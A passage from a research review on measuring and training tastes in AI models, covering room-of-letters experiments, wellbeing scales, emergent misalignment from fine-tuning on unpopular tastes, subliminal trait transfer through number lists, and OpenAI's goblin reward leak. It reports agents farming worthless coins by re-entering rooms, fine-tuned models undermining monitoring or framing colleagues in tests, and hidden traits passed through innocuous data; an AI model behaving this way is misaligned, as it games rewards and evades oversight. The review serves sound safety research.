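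| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, entry fees | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, entry rewards | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, entry fees | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, entry rewards | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

When they could explore freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read two or three letters in every room and spent the rest of their reading on the topics their earlier answers suggested they preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spread its reading evenly, so Tagliabue and Dung conclude that it had no apparent favourite.

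That conclusion may be too strong. The fees and rewards started only after the fourth letter, so each agent chose its first room freely in all 30 of its sessions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went to the favourite topics first in 16 of the 30, when chance would give seven or eight. Opus 4 did so in 23 and Sonnet 4 in 26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have had a weaker version of the same preference, which didn't last beyond the first room.

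Reading another letter in the same room also takes fewer steps than moving to another, so an agent that starts with its favourite topics and then stays out of inertia will produce a high count there. Starting each agent in a randomly chosen room would reduce this problem.

A bigger weakness is the choice of alternatives. Opus 4 could read about consciousness, debug code, write lists or be insulted. It might have preferred any friendly conversation to the other three options, whatever the subject. The experiment needed another room with equally pleasant letters on subjects the model had never mentioned. Without it, the results show that these models favour a broad type of letter, but not that they favour the topics they named.

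### What the coins measured

Tagliabue and Dung took the idea of prices from animal research, which tests how strongly an animal wants something by making it give up something else. They consider Opus 4's preference fairly robust because the model still read most about its favourite topics when the room containing them cost ten times as much as the cheapest room.

The fee was a weak deterrent, though. It applied to each entry, so an agent that paid 20 coins once could read all 20 letters. The coins had no other use, so agents had little reason to save them. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins. It often misjudged how much it had left, which may explain some of its saving.

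The rewards changed behaviour much more, and the averages understate the change because they include the four letters that each agent read before the rewards began. If agents divided those four letters among the rooms as they did in free exploration, Sonnet 4 would have read about 2.3 letters on its favourite topics before the announcement and almost none afterwards. Opus 4 would have read about 1.9 letters on its favourite topics and 2.6 critical letters after the announcement, so the rewards probably outweighed even its preference.

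Some agents stopped reading and collected coins by walking in and out of the room that paid the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gathered an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, which takes nearly 60 entries. Opus 4, by contrast, spent much of one session in the hallway, writing that it had to resist the urge to accumulate coins.

One possible reason that worthless coins outweigh an interest in consciousness is that the interest is weak. Another is that developers train models on tasks with scores, so an agent that sees coins attached to a room may infer that the experimenter wants it to go there. The experiment would then measure how readily the model adopts a goal from its surroundings. A better test would make the agent give up something it needs for its own purposes, such as moves from a limited supply.

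### Questions about wellbeing

Agreement between what a model says and what it does is less impressive if what it says keeps changing. Tagliabue and Dung tested the consistency of models' answers using different questions, from a 42-item scale that psychologists use to measure wellbeing through statements about topics such as purpose and independence. They gave it to the three Claude models and to Hermes 3, an open-weight model. Total scores can range from 42 to 294.

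They then added things that should make no difference. In one version, the model had to put its answer inside a block of computer code. In another, it first rated whether a short dialogue was suitable for a newspaper. In a third, it had to assume that it disliked cats. These are the average scores over about 20 repeats:

| Model | Plain question | Code block | Dialogue first | Dislikes cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
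| Opus 4 | 177.7 | 204.0 | 198.7 | 195.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | 190.6 | 202.2 | 198.0 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 210.0 | 212.6 | 253.1 | 235.7 |
| Hermes 3 | 160.7 | 165.2 | 167.3 | 154.7 |

The dialogue raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 43 points, or about one point per item on a seven-point scale. Two people confide their worries in the dialogue, so it might affect an answer about wellbeing. A code block raised Opus 4's score by 26 points, even though it has no such connection to wellbeing.

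Repeating the same version gave very similar totals, even though the model answered each of the 42 items in a separate conversation. Opus 4's totals typically varied by only four or five points. An experimenter who used just one version would have concluded that the model had a settled view of its own wellbeing. Tagliabue and Dung compare the pattern to a radio that jumps between clear stations when someone nudges the dial.

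These results concern only the wellbeing scale. Tagliabue and Dung didn't add code blocks or cats to the room experiment, so their work doesn't show whether such additions would change the choice of letters as much.

### Which tasks models choose

The earlier experiment in which GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks used twelve options. Ten were tasks from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4, the five that model had most preferred and the five it had least preferred. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

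The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking and set the rating of doing nothing to 0, which separates tasks the model dislikes from tasks it only likes less than others. On this scale, the model chooses a task rated 1 over doing nothing 73% of the time, and a task rated −1 27% of the time. Most tests of taste don't include the option of doing nothing, but an experimenter could add it by letting the model choose to see no picture.

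For both models, the ratings had the same signs whether the model replied in prose or in a structured format. This is an easy test to pass, because the disliked tasks included spreading a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants. The sizes of the ratings changed considerably between formats. In prose, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, and they had more room to reason before answering.

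When the options were pairs of tasks, a pair's rating roughly followed the sum of the two tasks' ratings. Haiku, however, rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated doing nothing above sequences of the same tasks. This need not be incoherent, since someone can be glad to write one poem and unwilling to write two. Neither model had to carry out the task it picked, so these are still stated preferences.

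Four of the five well-liked tasks were imaginative: a time traveller's monologue, a short philosophical poem, an art installation about animal senses, and a whimsical deep-sea creature. The five may misrepresent the full set by suggesting a taste for creative work, because Anthropic found no measurable link between Opus 4's preferences and a task's subject, such as science or the arts.

*Task Preferences*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later, larger test with comparisons among 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, the best predictors of a model's choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model to date, had the strongest preference for difficult tasks. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks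 that let it explore and act on its own.

Opus 4, by contrast, had slightly preferred easier tasks. The two tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but a preference that reverses between generations probably depends on training. Developers also train models for two of the best predictors, helpfulness and harmlessness. To test for taste, an experimenter would have to compare tasks that are equally helpful, harmless and difficult, such as designing a poster in muted colours or in bright ones.

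### Consistent answers that a model doubts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also covers the model's preferences about its own situation. In automated interviews, the model rated its feelings about its circumstances as mildly positive, and its ratings were highly consistent across interviews. The concern it raised most often was that these ratings might not be valid, because training alone could explain its positive answers.

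That concern also applies to a favourite colour. If a developer trained a model to say it likes green, it would do so in every interview. The consistency of that answer would be evidence about the training, but would not show whether the model also chose green in its designs.

The same system card describes trade-offs between being helpful and changes that might benefit the model. The model most often prioritized changes that would keep it informed, such as being told when it had made a harmful mistake. It chose such benefits over helpfulness less often than most earlier models. Helpfulness could similarly override an aesthetic preference. For example, a model that prefers plain pages might still fill one with ornament because the user seems to enjoy it.

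Other self-reports shift when the model has more to read. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally for their own sake at 41% in the main interviews, but at 15% to 35% when it had the draft system card and extensive internal documents. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck". A person might reasonably revise an estimate after reading the evidence, so the change alone doesn't show that the first answer was meaningless. Experimenters who ask about taste should still check whether a model's favourite picture changes after it reads a few reviews.

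### General principles and particular choices

A model can also endorse a principle and then choose against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured this with 23 general questions, each paired with several concrete scenarios. They asked the general question in ten paraphrases and took the share of answers that favoured a principle as the stated preference. The share of scenario choices that followed the same principle was the revealed preference. The gap between the two is:

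D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a gap of that size, a model that endorsed a principle in nine out of ten general answers would follow it in only about half of the scenarios. Some of the gap is noise, since chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.18 if a model were evenly split and each share were based on ten answers.

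On one item, GPT said that people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. It was then given the role of Peter, choosing between a very attractive woman and a woman of average looks who earned $20,000 more a year, and it chose the attractive woman. When the chooser was Kate and the options were men, GPT chose the man with the higher income. Asked why, it wrote about compatibility and long-term stability and didn't mention that the sexes had changed.

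In Gu and colleagues' study, the general question was about what people do, while in the scenarios the model had to answer as Peter or Kate. The first answer is therefore a prediction and the others are role-play. Gu and colleagues treat the second choice as a departure from the model's stated preference, but the gap may reflect a stereotype about men and women rather than any preference of GPT's own. To find a gap in taste, an experimenter should ask which of two styles the model itself prefers, then give it a task in which it has to pick one.

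The third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions but took sides in the concrete scenarios. Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison because of its neutral answers. A model could likewise answer that it has no favourite colour and still use the same colour in nearly everything it designs. Neutral answers are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks preferences.

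### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that when copies of the model talked to each other without a task, the conversations tended to turn to philosophy and consciousness, then grew increasingly euphoric. They often ended in Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and long stretches of near-silence with only full stops. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points, and some of these conversations reached it even after a hostile start.

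This is a free choice in one sense, since nobody asked for Sanskrit, and it is the only result here with a recognisable look. But each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt, much as captions and pictures prompted each other in the loops that ended in lighthouses and palaces. If each reply is slightly warmer than the last, the conversation can change a great deal over 30 replies without either copy preferring how it ends. When asked what it would most like to discuss, Opus 4 named consciousness, which matches the middle of these conversations better than the end.

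This can also happen without a second copy of the model. In Tagliabue and Dung's rooms, Sonnet 4 often stopped reading after about ten minutes and wrote one reflective diary entry after another, describing "a curious state of completion". The design probably encouraged this. The agent could see only its last 100 actions, so it lost track of how many letters remained, and each diary entry stayed in view while it wrote the next. Opus 4, with the same program, mostly avoided such loops but spent much of its time pausing to reflect.

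The emojis and empty lines may also just come from the subject. Much mystical writing is repetitive and sparse, and a model that drifts into the genre will probably copy its style. An experimenter could test this by telling the two copies to discuss only tax law. If the emojis and empty lines still appeared, the style would be the model's habit in long conversations on any subject.

### Free choice between styles

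*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a self-portrait by Claude Fable 5.2. A self-portrait leaves almost every visual decision to the model, but one picture can't show which choices would recur. A hundred self-portraits, made in separate conversations with differently worded prompts, would show whether the model keeps choosing the same colours and shapes.

Ren and colleagues' experiment with hidden supplies of pictures let models return to whichever they liked, though some of the pictures probably exploited the models' vision. The rooms of letters could provide a cleaner test. Every room would hold letters on the same 20 subjects, with the same requests, but the letters would be plain in one room, ornate in another, clipped in a third and in verse in a fourth. Differences in subject could then not explain where the agent went. For a vision-language model, the letters could have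 identical text and differ only in colour and typeface. Claude could then choose between the cream pages it tends to design and dark ones with a green accent.

An agent that has described a room as "beautifully written" may return to it because of that description, so the tour would need to change. The experimenter could show the agent a few letters from each room without asking for a summary. Asking the same model in a separate conversation which style it prefers would allow its stated preference to be compared with its choice of room, without one influencing the other.

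The preferences in such a test would probably be weaker than those in the original rooms, because two typefaces differ much less than a friendly letter about consciousness and an insult. Coins with no use were enough to outweigh even that larger difference. To measure a preference this slight, the experimenter could ask the agent to answer as many letters as it can in 60 moves, and make opening a letter in its favourite style take two moves instead of one. An agent that kept opening those letters would give up one ordinary letter for each.

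## Training a taste into a model

Researchers can learn that an agent favours a subject by watching which letters it reads, but this doesn't show what else in its behaviour depends on that preference. They can test this more directly by training a new taste into a model and checking what else changes. They usually do so by fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of examples.

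### Recorder solos and Soviet housing blocks

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned two models to express unpopular tastes. The idea came from earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect was discovered. Researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then suggested, for example, violence as a way to make quick money.

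Woodruff noticed that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or ways of cheating on tasks also tended to like art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. If the link also worked in reverse, training a model on those tastes alone might make it give harmful answers.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Woodruff made the training data. The tastes covered visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested unpopular preferences in each category, then wrote short exchanges in which a user asks about taste and an assistant replies in one sentence. The exchanges varied in setting, from casual conversation to art criticism, and in strength, from mild to controversial. In one, the assistant is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos, and in another it admires Soviet-era housing blocks. There were about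 5,000 examples, and none contained anything harmful.

After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original insecure-code experiment. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, also became misaligned.

To test whether the kind of taste mattered, Woodruff made a second dataset of popular tastes, expressed in the same settings and with the same force. Training on it caused notably less misalignment, and Tan and colleagues describe it as causing none. Assistants often decline to state personal tastes, so training one to state any taste might have weakened its other habits too. The comparison rules out this explanation, because the popular dataset would then have caused as much misalignment as the first.

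Woodruff also made four datasets with longer answers, varying how strong the preference was and whether it was popular. Training on unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length.

### Is unpopularity the cause?

Woodruff concludes that unpopularity is responsible. The controls support this, but unpopular answers differ from popular ones in other ways.

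A model is also less likely to express these tastes before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −log p for each piece of text, where p is the probability the model gave that text. If a model gives an answer praising Beethoven a probability of 0.2 and an answer praising recorder solos a probability of 0.0001, the penalties are 1.6 and 9.2, so the model has to change much more to learn the second answer. A larger change could have wider side effects, whatever the answer is about. A better control would use tastes that are just as unlikely but respectable, such as a love of 15th-century church music.

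Another problem is that Woodruff's starting list drew on tastes that misaligned models had expressed, so it wasn't a random sample of unpopular tastes. Some unpopular tastes may have no connection with harmful behaviour.

Training data doesn't have to express unpopular tastes to produce misaligned answers either. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Woodruff's tastes and, separately, on 200 harmless, factual answers about subjects such as manure and medical stool samples. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the tastes and 4.5% after training on the factual answers. With about 1,000 coherent answers in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

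### A contrary character or a damaged one

One popular explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give the answers in its training data and then plays that character. Someone who praises out-of-tune recorders without seeming to joke may be trying to provoke people, and might also give outrageous answers about other things.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a related experiment that supports this idea. His team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts about a person, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A favourite composer is a matter of taste, and training on it helped the model take on a whole character.

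Readers who commented on Woodruff's note suggested ways to test the explanation. The misalignment should shrink if the assistant sounded embarrassed about its tastes, because it would then seem honest rather than provocative. It should also shrink if the user asked for an unpopular taste, because an odd answer would then be cooperative. Another reader asked whether the model had learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the model endorses popular advice that is bad for people.

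Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removed it before testing. Misalignment fell substantially. They argue that without the instruction, the unpopular tastes suggest a malicious speaker, which pulls the model away from its usual character. With it, the speaker is malicious because of the instruction, so the model's usual character doesn't need to change.

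The taste remained. Tan and colleagues gave the models eight forced choices, with four wordings and the order of the options randomised:

| Type of choice | Unpopular option | Popular option |
|---|---|---|
| Song | Rebecca Black's "Friday" | Outkast's "Hey Ya!" |
| Film | *Sharknado* | *The Godfather* |
| Author | Stephenie Meyer | Ernest Hemingway |
| Video game | *Devil May Cry 2* | *Breath of the Wild* |
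| Smell | Sewage | Roses |
| Food | Snails | Sushi |
| Destination | Dubai | Paris |
| Bed | Waterbed | Foam mattress |

Models trained with the instruction still chose the unpopular options much more often than before. Only the songs belong to one of the five categories in the training data, so the taste seems to have spread to new kinds of object. But Meyer's *Twilight* novels were enormous bestsellers, and Hemingway's advantage over her is mostly prestige, so the models may have learned to prefer whatever critics look down on rather than whatever is unpopular. That would be roughly the opposite of the preference Jee and Shaw found for films.

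This result also shows that a model can learn to like sewage without becoming generally harmful, so the taste itself can't be causing the harmful answers.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that the training disrupts the model's old character more than it gives it a new one. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on Woodruff's tastes and some harmful datasets, then asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the fine-tuned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. Most also lost the ability to tell their own writing from another model's.

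The tests for misalignment were a truthfulness test, the usual questions, and two scenarios in which the model could undermine its monitoring or frame a colleague. On a scale where 1 is the worst, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 after training on the tastes. A second round of fine-tuning on 2,000 examples was enough to bring it down to between 0.05 and 0.08. Correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions and practice at recognising its own writing worked about equally well as training data for this second round. A model firmly committed to an evil character would presumably be harder to restore with general knowledge questions.

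General damage to the model may also be part of the explanation. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, 282 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on tastes were incoherent, so the training had harmed more than the model's values. They say they can't tell from their results whether the cause was a new character, lost ability or weakened safety training. An automated judge can mistake indifferent or wrong answers for misaligned ones.

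### How well the result has held up

The effect has appeared in at least four models, but its size is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues had different judges score the same answers from their taste-trained model, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. Their 5.9% therefore isn't directly comparable with Woodruff's 15.9%. Tagade and colleagues' 0.49 is an average of four quite different tests.

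It is also unclear whether the newest models react the same way. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored the change on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565, while the two most recent models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001. Qwen may have scored low because the training method could adjust only part of the model. Woodruff's tastes are in the researchers' collection but weren't among the 13 datasets, so someone could fairly easily run the same test with them.

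Narrow training may have such broad effects because the general behaviour is easier to learn. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that, for models trained on harmful data, becoming generally misaligned was a more stable and efficient solution than learning only the narrow task. Something similar could be true of taste. Giving contrary answers about everything may be easier to learn than giving them only about music and architecture.

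### A favourite animal passed on through numbers

The taste is explicit in Woodruff's training examples. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a preference can also pass from one model to another through data that contain no reference to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. Experimenters prompt one model, the teacher, by telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

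Tan and colleagues repeated this with owls and GPT-4.1, using around 30,000 lists of numbers. The untrained model named the owl as its favourite about 10% of the time, and the student 25%.

A prompt about owls slightly changes how often the teacher produces each digit, but not in a code that people could read. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues showing that the transfer of the preference depends on the teacher's digits that differ from those the student would have produced. When the experimenters left those digits out of the training, the student didn't pick up the preference.

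Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student need to start from the same base model. A simplified case shows why this could matter. Suppose both models start with the same internal numbers, and training shifts the teacher's by Δ. For a small shift, the teacher's outputs change by JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each internal number. If the student takes one small step towards matching those outputs, its own numbers change by:

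step = η JᵀJΔ

Here η is the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's shift is:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiments with owls and cats, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, not from training, so this calculation applies to them only roughly.

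Woodruff's effect doesn't have this limit. Examples written by Claude changed models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and nobody had told Claude to be harmful, so a hidden signal is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

### A preference that depends on the prompt

Nief and colleagues found that the transferred preference is fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. They varied the add-on's rank, which limits how complex a change it can make, and the system prompt, a short instruction before the conversation that tells the model, for example, that it is Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Without that training, it named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

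| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 4 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | "Qwen" | 9.1% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "Qwen" | "ChatGPT" | 17.6% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| "ChatGPT" | "ChatGPT" | 95.7% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | "Qwen" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The model named the wolf almost every time at the lower ranks when training and testing both used the ChatGPT prompt. When the test prompt instead identified the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, it almost never named the wolf. Training all of the model's weights instead of an add-on also eliminated the effect. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the same limits may not apply to GPT-4.1.

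The wolf preference shows how measurements of taste can mislead. An experimenter who always used the matching prompt could reword the question 50 ways and find a very strong preference, then see it disappear after changing a line of the prompt that has nothing to do with animals.

The trait that transfers may not be a liking, either. Tan and colleagues found that the transfer stopped if they told the student during training that it loved owls or that it hated them, but not if they told it that it loved birds. They suspect that the student learns to favour the word "owl". A good test would show the student pictures of owls and wolves without naming either animal and ask which it prefers.

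### The goblins

OpenAI found a similar spread by accident. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

"Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. Mentions within Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or roughly fortyfold, between December and March (Northeastern University, 2026).

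The cause was a reward that OpenAI used to train the personality. OpenAI wanted playful language and didn't realize that the reward also favored mentions of creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to give higher scores to those with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it during training. If the rate with the prompt went from 10 to 100 per thousand answers, for example, the rate without it might go from 0.1 to 1. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own answers as training data then strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5's training data contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without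 that personality.

OpenAI retired Nerdy, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

This is good evidence that a style rewarded in one setting can appear in others, although OpenAI worked out the cause only afterwards. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a firmer test. The goblins are weaker evidence of a preference, since they may only be a writing habit, like Claude's cream pages. To test for a preference, an experimenter could show GPT-5.5 two versions of an explanation, identical except for a goblin, and ask which is better written.

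### From trained tastes to natural ones

A taste trained into a model can generalize well beyond the training examples, but this doesn't show that models' existing preferences generalize as far.

Fine-tuning updates a model in one direction thousands of times, and the side effects may come from those updates rather than from the taste itself. A model that already likes Soviet housing blocks has not been trained this way. Before training any tastes, Woodruff found that some models both had unpopular tastes and gave harmful answers, but those models had also been fine-tuned.

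The popular tastes are probably a better guide to natural preferences, because models mostly favour conventional choices such as acclaimed films, fashionable names, and pictures of kittens and mountain lakes. When Woodruff trained conventional tastes into models, little else seemed to change, at least on questions designed to detect harm. Nobody checked whether those models also wrote differently or designed different web pages.

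If a model already prefers *Yojimbo* to *Cars 2*, an experimenter could test whether that preference is part of a broader taste by training the model to reverse it. Using only film titles, the experimenter would train one copy to choose commercial films over acclaimed ones, and a second copy to make choices that are just as unlikely but unrelated to acclaim, such as always picking the longer title. They would then compare how the two copies choose between songs, paintings and typefaces, and how they write when nobody mentions taste. If the first copy also starts to favour bestsellers over Hemingway and the second doesn't, the original preference was probably part of a broader taste. If only the first copy's film choices change, the preference was probably just about films.
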